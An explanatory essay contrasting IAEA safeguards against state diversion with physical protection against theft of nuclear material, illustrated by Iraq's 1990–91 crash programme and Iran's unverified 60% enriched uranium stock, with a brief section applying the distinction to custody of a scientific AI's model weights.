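# Nuclear Safeguards Against Diversion by States and Physical Security Against Theft, and What They Imply for the Custodian of a Scientific AI

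## Two systems for guarding the same material

Two separate systems guard the world's civilian nuclear material. Under international safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body in Vienna, uses accounting, inspection and surveillance to check that a state has not diverted its nuclear material to weapons. Physical protection uses barriers, alarms, guards and access rules to keep thieves and saboteurs away from the same material, and each state runs its own. Both systems count uranium and plutonium and use seals and cameras, often in the same room. People in the field still confuse them. *Comparison Between Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security* (Larsen, Crawford and Gibbs) warns that some states wrongly assume that material under international safeguards is also secure against theft.

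### Why the material needs guarding

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose atoms split when hit by a neutron and release neutrons that split more atoms. Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 matter most. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90%. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces. Reactors make it from uranium, and reprocessing plants separate it from the spent fuel.

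Those large, expensive plants are the slow part of making a bomb, and anyone who obtains the finished material can skip them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) puts the time needed to turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components at 7 to 10 days. That estimate assumes the bomb-maker has already built the workshops, rehearsed the process on substitute metal and tested the non-nuclear parts.

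Nuclear material can be diverted or stolen. Diversion is a state's removal of declared nuclear material from peaceful use, for weapons or unknown purposes. Theft is removal by someone whom the responsible custodian, the organisation that holds the material, has not authorised. Locks and guards help against thieves but not against a government that employs the guards.

The IAEA's database of material outside regulatory control, which includes thefts and losses, received 236 incident reports from 34 states in 2025, according to Environment Africa Magazine (2026). The database covers other radioactive material as well as uranium and plutonium, and most of its incidents have no link to trafficking or malice.

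### Safeguards: an outside check on the state

The legal basis for safeguards is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to make or acquire any. In Article III they agree to let the IAEA verify that promise under an agreement each state concludes with the agency.

The template for these agreements is INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971. A "comprehensive" agreement on this model covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In a 2025 report, the IAEA counted only three non-weapon parties to the NPT with no comprehensive agreement in force. But having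 an agreement in force does not guarantee inspections. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of the procedures, and the original version did not require them to admit inspectors. The Board called this a weakness in 2005 and rewrote the text. Fifteen states still had the old version after the 2024 round of amendments.

INFCIRC/153 limits the aim of safeguards to the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown", and deterrence of such diversion through the risk of early detection. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, notes that inspectors are unlikely ever to find a bomb, so a rule that required proof of one would be useless. The phrase "purposes unknown" lets the agency raise the alarm over material that has left peaceful use without having to show where it went. Carlson adds that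 the Board cannot treat every unexplained gap as diversion. In his reading, it needs enough evidence to find diversion more likely than not, and it must seriously consider any reasonable explanation the state offers.

Carlson also thinks the legal meaning of diversion covers undeclared material as well. If it did not, a state could escape the ban by never declaring the uranium it meant to use. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary described diversion as the undeclared removal of declared material from a safeguarded facility, a definition he calls too narrow. The 2022 edition refers to material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material the state has hidden.

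In practice, the state first sets up a national accounting system, sends the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility, and declares what material the facility holds and every later change. The agency and the state divide the facility into material balance areas, zones where everything that enters and leaves can be measured. Inspectors then visit to compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, measure some of them, and take samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, seals on containers and cameras in storerooms preserve what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing where the material is and that nobody has altered it. Once a year the agency reports its conclusion about each state.

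For a long time, IAEA safeguards meant checking that declared material was still at declared sites. Since secret programmes were discovered in the 1990s in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, the IAEA has also looked for undeclared material throughout a state. It has wider access in states that have accepted a further agreement, the Additional Protocol.

When a state's nuclear material accounts do not balance, IAEA inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct it and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153 also lets the Board make this report when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". This provision is strong because obstructing inspectors does not protect a state from being reported. By mid-2022, according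 to Carlson, the IAEA had reported six states: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The IAEA does not seize the material itself, and other governments decide what to do after a report.

#### How much, and how fast

The basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be excluded. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 90% enrichment, about 28 kg of uranium metal contains that much uranium-235 and takes up roughly a litre and a half. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are larger than the amount in the finished device.

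The time available for detection depends on the form of the material. The IAEA allows 7 to 10 days for metal, one to three weeks for oxides and other unirradiated compounds, one to three months for material still inside spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low enriched uranium. The 2001 glossary set looser targets for inspectors, with one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low enriched uranium. A state with metal in its vault could therefore finish its components between two monthly visits. Larsen and colleagues justify a timescale of months by the cost and complexity of a weapons programme. This argument seems fair for a state that starts from nothing, but weaker for one that has done everything except take the metal.

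#### The five weapon states

None of this is compulsory for the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, which the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Each has instead signed a voluntary offer agreement, under which the state lists civilian facilities or material and the IAEA chooses what to inspect from the list. The offers were meant partly to reassure non-weapon states, which worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. At the selected facilities, the agency looks for withdrawals of material that the agreement does not permit. The agreements do not cover military stocks, and no international inspector is responsible for finding out whether a weapon state has put its own uranium into bombs.

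### Physical protection: each state on its own

While governments were negotiating INFCIRC/153, the IAEA took the position that control over nuclear material was exclusively the state's responsibility and that monitoring it directly was outside the agency's scope. The two systems have been separate since then. In 1972 the agency published a booklet of recommendations on physical protection, which later developed into its present guidance, INFCIRC/225. The guidance is voluntary for states.

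Binding law on physical protection came with the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM). It opened for signature in March 1980 and entered into force in 1987, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*. Its protection standards cover material in international transport and sort it into three categories, as shown in the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). When the most dangerous material is stored during a shipment, it must be kept in a fenced and watched area, with access only for people whose trustworthiness has been checked and with guards in close contact with a response force.

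The 1980 treaty deliberately focused on shipments. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, states insisted during the negotiations that protection inside their borders was a domestic matter. The treaty's articles on crime and cooperation still applied to civilian material in domestic use. Each party had to make theft of such material a crime, even if the material never crossed a border, and had to help other states recover stolen material.

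An amendment of July 2005 filled most of the gap. It extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport, and it added protection against sabotage. It also set out twelve principles, including that the state should name a competent authority independent of whoever promotes nuclear energy, base its protection on a current assessment of the threat, and require several layers of defence. Organisations should also give priority to security culture, the habits and beliefs that determine whether staff follow the rules. States are to apply these principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Because the amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the parties, it did not enter into force until May 2016.

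Under the amended treaty, responsibility for physical protection within a state "rests entirely with that State". Each state must have its own system of inspection, but no foreign inspector checks whether it works. NTI notes that the convention itself does not provide for inspections. Parties must report a theft to other states that appear to be affected, but they need not share information that would endanger their own security. They can also opt out of binding dispute settlement, as China, France, Russia and others have.

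The secrecy is reasonable, because a frank report on a facility's weak points would help a thief. But it means that other governments mostly have to take a state's word that its material is secure. The closest thing to an outside review is a visit by an IAEA advisory team, which comes only at the state's invitation. France, Switzerland and Rwanda have all hosted one.

The IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, published in 2025 for the amendment's twentieth anniversary, reports 165 parties to the convention and 138 to the amendment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* lists all five recognised weapon states, as well as India, Israel and Pakistan, among the amendment's parties. Physical protection rules therefore formally bind countries where safeguards apply to very little, though the treaty limits the obligation by excluding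 material for military purposes. Security Council Resolution 1540, of 2004, also requires every UN member to maintain "appropriate effective" accounting and physical protection, but does not specify how much is enough.

Physical protection is one part of nuclear security, which also includes staff vetting, control of material inside the plant and computer security.

### One can in a vault

Suppose a research reactor's vault holds forty cans of highly enriched uranium, each containing 2.5 kg of uranium-235. Ten cans make one significant quantity.

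An IAEA inspector treats a can of uranium as an entry in the state's declaration, which lists its number, weight and enrichment. The inspector finds the can and checks that the number on its seal matches the agency's record. If the can is one of those picked for measurement, the inspector weighs it and confirms the enrichment with a gamma-ray detector. The inspector also reviews the camera footage since the last visit. Together, these checks show whether the state still has the material it declared, in the place it declared.

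The operator's security staff look at the same can and ask who could steal it. The vault holds 100 kg of uranium-235, and Annex II of the CPPNM places 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium in the top category. So there should be a fence, an alarm on the door, and guards who can reach the vault before an intruder leaves it. Only a few vetted people may enter, always in pairs. A radiation detector at the exit should catch anyone carrying uranium out in a bag. Someone checks the seals between full inventories, because a loss found after a month would give the thief a month's head start.

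Matthew Bunn of Harvard's Belfer Center illustrates the difference between safeguards and security in *IAEA Releases Guidelines on Nuclear Material Control and Accounting* (2015). If workers leave potential bomb material out on a table overnight, he writes, it does not matter much for safeguards. The material is still there in the morning, the accounts balance, and the state has diverted nothing. It could matter a great deal for security, because the material spent the night outside the vault. Safeguards inspectors also do not check how many people have access to the vault, or whether anyone watches the people who handle the material. Bunn considers both essential to a good security programme.

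In the reverse case, physical protection fails. A ministry orders the reactor's director to hand over ten cans and replace them with look-alikes filled with natural uranium. The lorry arrives with valid papers, two authorised people open the vault, and the guards let the lorry through the gate. No alarm sounds, because nobody has broken a rule that the guards enforce. Only someone who does not answer to the ministry, and who measures the cans instead of reading their labels, is likely to find the switch.

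Sampling shows how far apart the two aims are. Say that inspectors count all forty cans but measure only eight, chosen at random. If the state has swapped ten, the chance that all eight are genuine is

(30 × 29 × … × 23) / (40 × 39 × … × 33) ≈ 0.08,

so the inspectors catch the switch about 92% of the time. If a thief has swapped a single can, the same eight measurements find it only 8 times in 40, or 20%. To be 90% sure of catching the thief they would have to measure 36 cans. The inspectors have not been careless. Their goal is the loss of a significant quantity, while a security system has to worry about one can, or, as Larsen and colleagues put it, about grams.

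### Shared tools, different ends

Building two accounting systems from scratch would be wasteful, and nobody recommends it. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, the 2015 guide that prompted Bunn's article, shows operators how to use their accounts to guard against insiders, people with authorised access who use it for theft or sabotage, or to help others do so. The guide warns that an insider may be a facility manager or work in the accounting department.

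Guards need the accounts to help establish whether material was stolen and what was taken. West (2018), in *Nuclear Security Objectives of an NMAC System*, a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines a plant with the best guards and toughest fences in the world. At the end of a shift the staff pass the access point and drive away, and the guards and fences may not detect whether one of them stole something. In another of West's examples, an armed gang attacks the plant. Everyone knows about the attack, but the accounting system is needed to establish what the gang took.

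Accounting is slow, however, and people can dismiss what it shows. Bunn recalls a 2005 accident at THORP, a British reprocessing plant with a state-of-the-art accounting system. When the accounts showed plutonium missing, the operators told the accountants that the system must be at fault. The shortfall grew from one accounting period to the next, but many months passed before anyone discovered that acid containing 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities, had leaked into a basement cell. Nobody had stolen anything, but the same reaction could have helped a patient thief avoid detection.

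The two systems also use material balance areas of different sizes. Small areas, each with one person in charge, are best for security because a loss can then be traced to a particular room and a few suspects. The IAEA does not have to identify the culprit, so it can use large areas, sometimes a whole site, which reduces the number of measurements.

The two systems differ more deeply in whom they trust. Security staff treat the operator's books as evidence of what ought to be in the vault, and a prosecutor may one day use them in court. A safeguards inspector treats the books as a claim by the party under suspicion. The IAEA glossary lists ways a state might cheat, including overstating shipments, understating production, replacing real fuel elements with dummies, tampering with cameras, and borrowing material from another site for the length of an inspection. An employee who steals might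 also falsify records, but can rarely arrange to borrow uranium from another reactor. The agency therefore checks sites against one another and sends samples to a laboratory that does not depend on the operator's instruments.

In both systems, a seal shows that someone has opened a container but does not prevent them from opening it. When an operator finds its own seal broken, West's course recommends measuring the contents, telling security staff, taking an inventory if anything is missing, and considering an accident as well as a crime. When inspectors find an IAEA seal broken, the people best placed to explain it may also have broken it. The agency has lost its continuity of knowledge and must measure again. An operator's seal, however good, therefore cannot replace the agency's, and the same is true of a camera whose recordings the operator can edit.

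Neither system should rely too heavily on seals. Bunn cites a review of more than 200 types of commercial seal, which Roger Johnston and his team carried out about a decade before Bunn's article. The team defeated every type with tools from a hardware shop, in 2.7 minutes on average and in ways that the usual checks would have missed. Expensive high-tech seals were not generally harder to defeat than cheap ones. Johnston later told Bunn that the situation had improved slightly. The result covers commercial seals and the inspection routines of the time, so it does not show how secure the IAEA's own seals are, but it is a good reason to back up any seal with a camera and a fresh measurement.

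Larsen and colleagues think that a state that builds strong domestic accounting against theft will have most of what it needs to report to the IAEA, but that accounts built only to satisfy the IAEA will typically be inadequate against theft.

| | Safeguards | Physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The state that holds the material, with the operator possibly on its side | Thieves and saboteurs, including insiders |
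| Who detects | IAEA inspectors, with their own seals, cameras and measurements | The operator's staff, guards and alarms, under a national regulator |
| Who responds | The IAEA Board, then the Security Council and other governments | Guards on site, then the police or armed forces of the state |
| Legal force | Binding agreements with a right of inspection; voluntary for the five weapon states | Binding treaty for its parties, with no international inspection; IAEA guidance is optional |

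Some of the confusion between the two systems comes from the word "safeguards". The IAEA never uses it for guards and fences, but in some states, Larsen and colleagues note, it simply means security. The main example is the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian nuclear sites. The Commission uses "domestic safeguards" to mean protection against theft and sabotage, and it labels sensitive details of guards and alarms "Safeguards Information". An American plant can therefore have extensive safeguards in this sense even if no IAEA inspector ever visits it.

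### A scientific AI and its custodian

The distinction between a thief and an owner who breaks a promise also applies to a scientific AI, which is an AI built to explain and predict. It answers questions with probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. Guarding it mainly means guarding its model weights, the file of learned numbers that constitutes a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the file can run the model, given enough computing power. The custodian is the organisation that holds the weights and decides who may use the system, and the host state is the state where the weights are held and whose law applies to them. An employee or a hacker might steal the weights, or use the system without permission and without taking the file. The custodian or the host state might use the system for purposes it had promised to avoid, which locks could not detect. Unlike the theft of a can of uranium,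 copying the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory would find nothing missing.

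## Iraq, 1990 to 1991: a state plans to take its own inspected uranium

In mid-August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait, its government ordered scientists to build a nuclear weapon within six months, using reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. In January 1991 a US-led coalition bombed the plant where the scientists planned to extract the uranium, before any fuel had gone into it. The IAEA learned of the plan only in August 1995, after General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had given the order, left for Jordan.

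### The declared fuel and the hidden programme

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969. The fuel was at Tuwaitha, a large research centre about 20 miles south of Baghdad, where Iraq ran a Soviet-supplied reactor, the IRT-5000, and a small French one, Tammuz-2. Israeli aircraft had destroyed a bigger French reactor there, Tammuz-1 or Osirak, in 1981. The IAEA's later report to the Security Council (published in United Nations, 1997) lists the highly enriched fuel that inspectors verified on 19 and 20 November 1990. The weights are from before irradiation.

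| Enrichment | Elements | Condition | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 1 | Fresh | 0.4 kg |
| 93% | 38 | Very lightly irradiated | 11.1 kg |
| 80% | 68 | Fresh | 11.0 kg |
| 80% | 96 | Irradiated, 34 of them still in the reactor core | 15.5 kg |
| 36% | 13 | 10 fresh, 3 irradiated | 1.6 kg |

That makes about 39.5 kg of uranium-235, or just over one and a half significant quantities. Some of it was much easier to use than the rest, because fuel that has been in a reactor contains radioactive fission products that complicate chemical processing. The 107 elements in the first three rows had few or none of these products. They contained 26 kg of uranium, of which 22.4 kg was uranium-235.

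Iraq was also running a second, undeclared nuclear programme. In *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), David Albright reports that the programme included at least five enrichment methods and cost more than $1 billion. He took part in the post-war inspections and interviewed many of the Iraqis involved. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who led the enrichment work, told inspectors that the work could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack on Osirak.

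The main method was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnet bends a beam of uranium ions so that the lighter uranium-235 lands in a different collector. The United States had used it in the Second World War and then abandoned it. It suited Iraq because much of the technology was in the open literature and the main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began building a copy at Ash Sharqat. A separate group at Rashdiya worked on gas centrifuges, using secret drawings from German experts.

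Neither effort was close to supplying a bomb. The electromagnetic machines had made about 1.3 kg of low enriched uranium and almost nothing more enriched, and the IAEA thought Tarmiya would have needed extraordinary luck to produce 15 kg of highly enriched uranium before 1994. The centrifuge group had a working prototype but would have needed a thousand such machines to make 10 kg a year.

Much of the early research took place at Tuwaitha itself. The areas the IAEA inspected took up "not much more than a quarter of the site", according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), an account by a former member of the agency's post-war Action Team. In the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, describes escorts leading inspectors along fixed paths that avoided the secret buildings, and staff rehearsing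 answers for days before the visits. Iraq had also placed one of its own physicists in the IAEA as an inspector, and learned the agency's procedures well through him and others.

### The crash programme

By August 1990, Iraq was designing a weapon but had no uranium of its own for it. The crash programme was meant to get the uranium from the Tuwaitha fuel.

Project 601 was to extract the uranium. Workers cleared old equipment out of a French-supplied laboratory at Tuwaitha whose concrete cells were built for handling radioactive material. They installed a chemical plant that would dissolve fuel elements in acid and separate the uranium with solvents. Project 602, in another building on the site, would turn the resulting solution into an oxide, then a fluoride, and finally small lumps of metal. A third team, at Rashdiya, was to build a cascade of 50 centrifuges to enrich some of the 80% uranium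 to 93%.

The chemists designed and built the extraction plant in little more than three months and tested it with natural uranium in December. Iraqi officials told the IAEA that the plant was ready for the real fuel in early January 1991 and that the staff had asked Kamel for permission to start, which he did not give. The longer version of Albright's history on exportcontrols.info dates the plant's completion to mid-January. It also says the staff cut the ends off one fuel element in preparation, while the IAEA report says they removed the end caps from three. Most of Project 602's equipment was also working.

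The centrifuges were far behind. Only about 20 of the 50 rotors in stock were good enough, and the embargo on Iraq had cut off further parts. The IAEA considered a working cascade within six months utopian. Hamza said his colleagues were calculating whether a bomb could use the less enriched uranium directly, so the lack of a cascade might not have stopped them.

Coalition bombs wrecked both buildings at Tuwaitha in January. Iraq salvaged equipment and drew up plans to rebuild the extraction plant at Tarmiya. The new design is dated 8 June 1991, more than three months after the war ended.

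### Would inspectors have noticed in time?

Inspectors normally visited Tuwaitha twice a year. On their last routine visit before the war, in November 1990, they found no evidence of a breach (London Review of Books, 1991). They were right, since every fuel element was still there. According to the Middle East Policy Council's account, Iraqi officials later admitted that they had intended to take the fuel after that inspection. The next visit would have been around 20 May 1991.

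The extraction plant could handle one element a day, perhaps two. If Kamel had given permission on 6 January, the plant would have dissolved all 107 easy elements by about 1 March at two a day, or by about 23 April at one a day. Inspectors arriving on 20 May would have been between four and eleven weeks late. Starting in mid-January would have shortened that delay by less than two weeks.

After that, the Iraqis still had to turn the uranium into metal, which the IAEA thought they could have done by the middle of 1991. The May inspection might have come shortly before or after they finished this step. They also had to finish designing the explosive lenses that squeeze the uranium and the device that starts the chain reaction. Several inspectors told Albright that Iraq could have had a nuclear explosive by the end of 1991, and perhaps by the middle of the year, though he calls this estimate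 highly uncertain. A missile warhead would have taken much longer.

So the alarm would probably have come between a few weeks and seven months before Iraq had a bomb, but too late to save the fuel. Foreign governments would have known that Iraq had taken enough uranium for a weapon, but they would have been looking for a few dozen kilograms of solution or metal in a country that was good at hiding things.

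More frequent inspections would have made a large difference. If inspectors had come monthly, the Iraqis could have processed at most 30 to 60 elements before inspectors counted the rest. Even the 60 richest elements held only about 15 kg of uranium-235. Iraq could have kept the inspectors out, but that would have raised the alarm even sooner.

Inspections twice a year fell well short of the IAEA's own targets of one month for fresh highly enriched uranium and three months for irradiated material. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, blames such shortfalls on the agency's limited resources and the resistance of member states. The counting rules may also have contributed, because the targets concern the sudden loss of a significant quantity or more, and Iraq's fresh highly enriched fuel came to about half of one. The lightly irradiated elements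 brought the total close to a full significant quantity, and the Iraqi chemists expected little more trouble from them than from fresh fuel.

### The guards worked for the diverter

Physical protection could not have stopped any of this. The guards at Tuwaitha answered to the government that had ordered the diversion, and the scientists who would have collected the fuel had every authorisation they needed. Both processing plants were on the site, so the fuel would never have passed the gate, and a radiation detector there would not have found it. The unused fuel was under IAEA seals, but no inspector was due back to check them until about May.

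At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff took irradiated highly enriched fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. A security officer might have praised them for getting dangerous material away from a target, but the move broke the IAEA's continuity of knowledge, and the agency had to find and measure everything again. Albright treats the movement of the fuel as partial evidence that Iraq hoped to resume the crash programme. But when the first post-war team arrived in May 1991, the Iraqis readily pointed out the pits and helped with the measurements.

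### Correct but not complete

The IAEA's inspectors visited Iraq's declared fuel too rarely, and they could see almost nothing that Iraq had not declared. Daily visits to the fuel store would have solved only the first problem.

Safeguards specialists call this the difference between correctness and completeness. A state's declaration is correct if the material it lists is present in the stated form and amount, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Iraq's account of its research-reactor fuel was correct, but after the war it admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Some came from Brazil and Niger, which were outside the NPT at the time and had no duty to tell the agency about the sales. Iraqi chemists had also secretly made a few grams of plutonium, partly by irradiating home-made fuel in the IRT-5000, a reactor that inspectors regularly visited.

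Inspectors needed powers beyond ordinary safeguards to find the rest. Security Council Resolution 687, passed in April 1991 after Iraq's defeat, required Iraq to declare its whole nuclear programme and gave inspectors the right to search for anything it left out. The first team found stripped buildings at Tuwaitha. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the team found an electricity supply much too large for one. After the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets from the electromagnetic programme. In June, soldiers refused inspectors entry at the front of a military camp, so two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with equipment from the programme. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme on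 7 July.

Even these inspectors missed important things. They went to Rashdiya in the summer of 1991 and found no sign of enrichment work, because the staff had removed the equipment and cleaned the site. Iraq did not admit that the centre existed until 1993. Inspectors could not enter the hall intended for the 50 centrifuges because it was full of cement bags. When they examined the empty room in 1996, they could still see an engineer's marks for the two rows of machines. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee considered that Iraq might be attempting a crash programme with safeguarded fuel, according to the Iraq Inquiry, but it wrongly assumed that centrifuges were Iraq's only route to enrichment.

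### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded to the problem of undeclared sites mainly with the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which its Board approved in 1997 after four years of work. The protocol supplements a state's safeguards agreement and expands both what the state must declare and where inspectors may go.

Under the older rules, states mostly had to declare activities that involved nuclear material. A state that accepts the protocol must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, and factories that make certain equipment, including centrifuge rotors and electromagnetic separators. It must describe every building on a nuclear site and its purpose. The protocol also covers large stocks and imports of uranium concentrate, such as the shipments from Niger.

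Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to enter any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. In Iraq this might have exposed the crash programme itself. On 19 and 20 November 1990, while inspectors were counting fuel at Tuwaitha, workers in a laboratory elsewhere on the site were partway through installing the extraction plant. Under the protocol, the inspectors could have asked to see that laboratory the same day. The Iraqis might have refused or stalled, but they could not have kept the inspectors from the laboratory just by leading them along another route.

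Environmental sampling is the other important tool. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for uranium particles and measures their enrichment. Operators find it hard to keep particles from escaping, and the analysis is precise enough to show that highly enriched uranium was made in a building where the state declared only low enriched uranium. The IAEA began routine sampling in enrichment plants in the mid-1990s, and the protocol lets it take samples in many more places.

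The protocol does not give the IAEA the powers it had in Iraq after the war. No state has to accept it, and a state that has accepted it can still bar inspectors, as Iran later did. If the agency asks to take samples at a place the state has not declared, the state may say it cannot provide access and offer a nearby location or other means instead. Inspectors cannot compel scientists to talk to them, and they need further approval from the Board to sample air or water over a wide area.

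The agency also has to know roughly where to look. Tarmiya's power supply gave it away, but a modern centrifuge plant is much less conspicuous. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer quoted by Cochran, estimated that a plant able to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year could fit into about 500 square metres and run on less than 100 kilowatts. It would normally leak very little. In a passage on Iraq reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the IAEA warned that finding "no indication" of banned activity was different from establishing that there was none.

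If the IAEA uses the protocol to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may inspect the declared material less often, reasoning that a state without secret plants would need longer to convert any material it took. But Iraq built its extraction plant in little more than three months, so even a sound conclusion about a state's hidden facilities could be out of date within months.

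### Can detection ever be timely?

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks inspections cannot give enough warning for some materials. He accepts the IAEA's estimate that turning metal into bomb components takes 7 to 10 days, since by his reconstruction Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He argues that even inspecting that often would not help much, because ten days is too short for the agency's staff to report to the Board and the Board to report to the Security Council, let alone for diplomacy to work.

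Cochran makes a different argument about plants that separate plutonium from spent fuel. Measurements there are never exact, so every inventory leaves a difference between the amount on the books and the amount physically found, known as material unaccounted for. He puts it at 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium passing through. A large plant handling 800 tonnes of fuel a year, with a plutonium content of about 1%, would separate 8,000 kg, so the uncertainty would be 40 to 80 kg a year. A state could take a bomb's worth every five to ten weeks and hide the loss within that margin, and no inspection schedule would fix this.

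Cochran also thinks the significant quantities are about eight times too high. The Iraqi case gives some support to the claim that they are too high, but not to the factor of eight. The easy fuel at Tuwaitha held slightly less than one significant quantity, yet inspectors took seriously the possibility that Iraq could have made one weapon from its stock. Albright's projections also assume a design needing 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium.

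His remedy is to bar non-weapon states from holding a significant quantity of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, and from having any enrichment or reprocessing plants. The first part is practical for many research reactors. The IAEA removed Iraq's reactor fuel, and the last shipment left in February 1994. The second part would require countries such as Japan to give up large civilian industries that are legal under the NPT, while the weapon states kept theirs.

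Safeguards that detect diversion a little late may still deter it, because a government may hold back if it expects to be caught at all. Iraq's behaviour before 1990 fits this fairly well. It had enough inspected uranium for a weapon in its own storeroom and still spent more than a billion dollars trying to make its own in secret. A 1987 Iraqi study strongly implied a plan to feed safeguarded low enriched uranium from Italy into the Tarmiya machines, but Iraq never did so. Other factors could also explain this restraint. Iraq's bomb design was not ready, so taking the fuel early would have risked exposure for little gain, and a country that wanted an arsenal had reason to build enrichment plants anyway. If inspections did deter Iraq, part of their effect was to push the work into places where inspectors did not go.

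The deterrent failed in August 1990. Iraq was by then under a UN embargo and expected a war, and an IAEA report to the Security Council could have done little to worsen either. Inspection deters a government that still has something to lose by being found out, and Iraq's leaders had concluded that a bomb might be worth more to them than what they still had to lose.

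## Iran, 2025 to 2026: inspectors lose sight of a stockpile

The IAEA's last figure for Iran's most sensitive uranium, enriched up to 60%, is 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors have not seen the material since. By late November 2026, Iran had not told the agency how much was left or where it was.

The old figure is fairly reliable. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the total. The agency based its figure for the other 8 kg on Iran's declarations and the past operating records of its plants. If all the uranium was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi,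 the agency's Director General, said in 2025 that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

Enriching uranium from 60% to weapon grade takes little additional work, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 comes out early in enrichment. By the standard formula for separative work, a country that has enriched natural uranium to 60% has already done about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%. Iran is the only NPT party without nuclear weapons that has made uranium at this level.

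The stock is also compact. It consists of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, which is solid at room temperature. The compound would weigh about 650 kg and take up roughly 130 litres, less than a bathtub holds. Its steel cylinders add weight and bulk, but one or two lorries could probably carry everything.

Inspectors should normally check such material every month. In July 2025 the agency told Iran that the check was already overdue, according to the IAEA's 27 February report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). When the Board met on 19 November 2026, seventeen months had passed.

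### How inspectors keep track, and why a gap is hard to close

Continuity of knowledge starts when inspectors weigh a cylinder of uranium hexafluoride and confirm its enrichment. They then seal the cylinder and often put a camera in the room. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the images show that nobody touched the cylinder, inspectors can still rely on the original measurement. When the operator feeds the material into centrifuges, inspectors track the uranium through the plant by comparing what goes in with what comes out.

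Each step relies on the one before it. An unbroken seal would still be good evidence about its own cylinder after seventeen months, if inspectors could reach it. A camera that has lost power or run out of memory has recorded nothing for the rest of the gap. If someone has opened a cylinder, its old measurement is weak evidence of what it holds now, because they could have moved hexafluoride to another container. Iraq's reactor fuel was easier to recover in 1991 because it came in separate elements that inspectors could count.

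Inspectors who return to Iran can measure everything again, which would give them a new starting point but would not explain any difference from the old total. Suppose Iran showed them 400 kg and said that bombs had destroyed the rest. The missing 40.9 kg would contain about 24.5 kg of uranium-235, almost exactly one significant quantity. Hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air and leaves uranium compounds on nearby surfaces, so samples from the rubble could confirm that some of it had escaped. But inspectors would have trouble telling from the samples whether the bombs had scattered 40 kg or 4 kg. They would also want Iran's records for the missing months, but Iran could have written those to fit its story.

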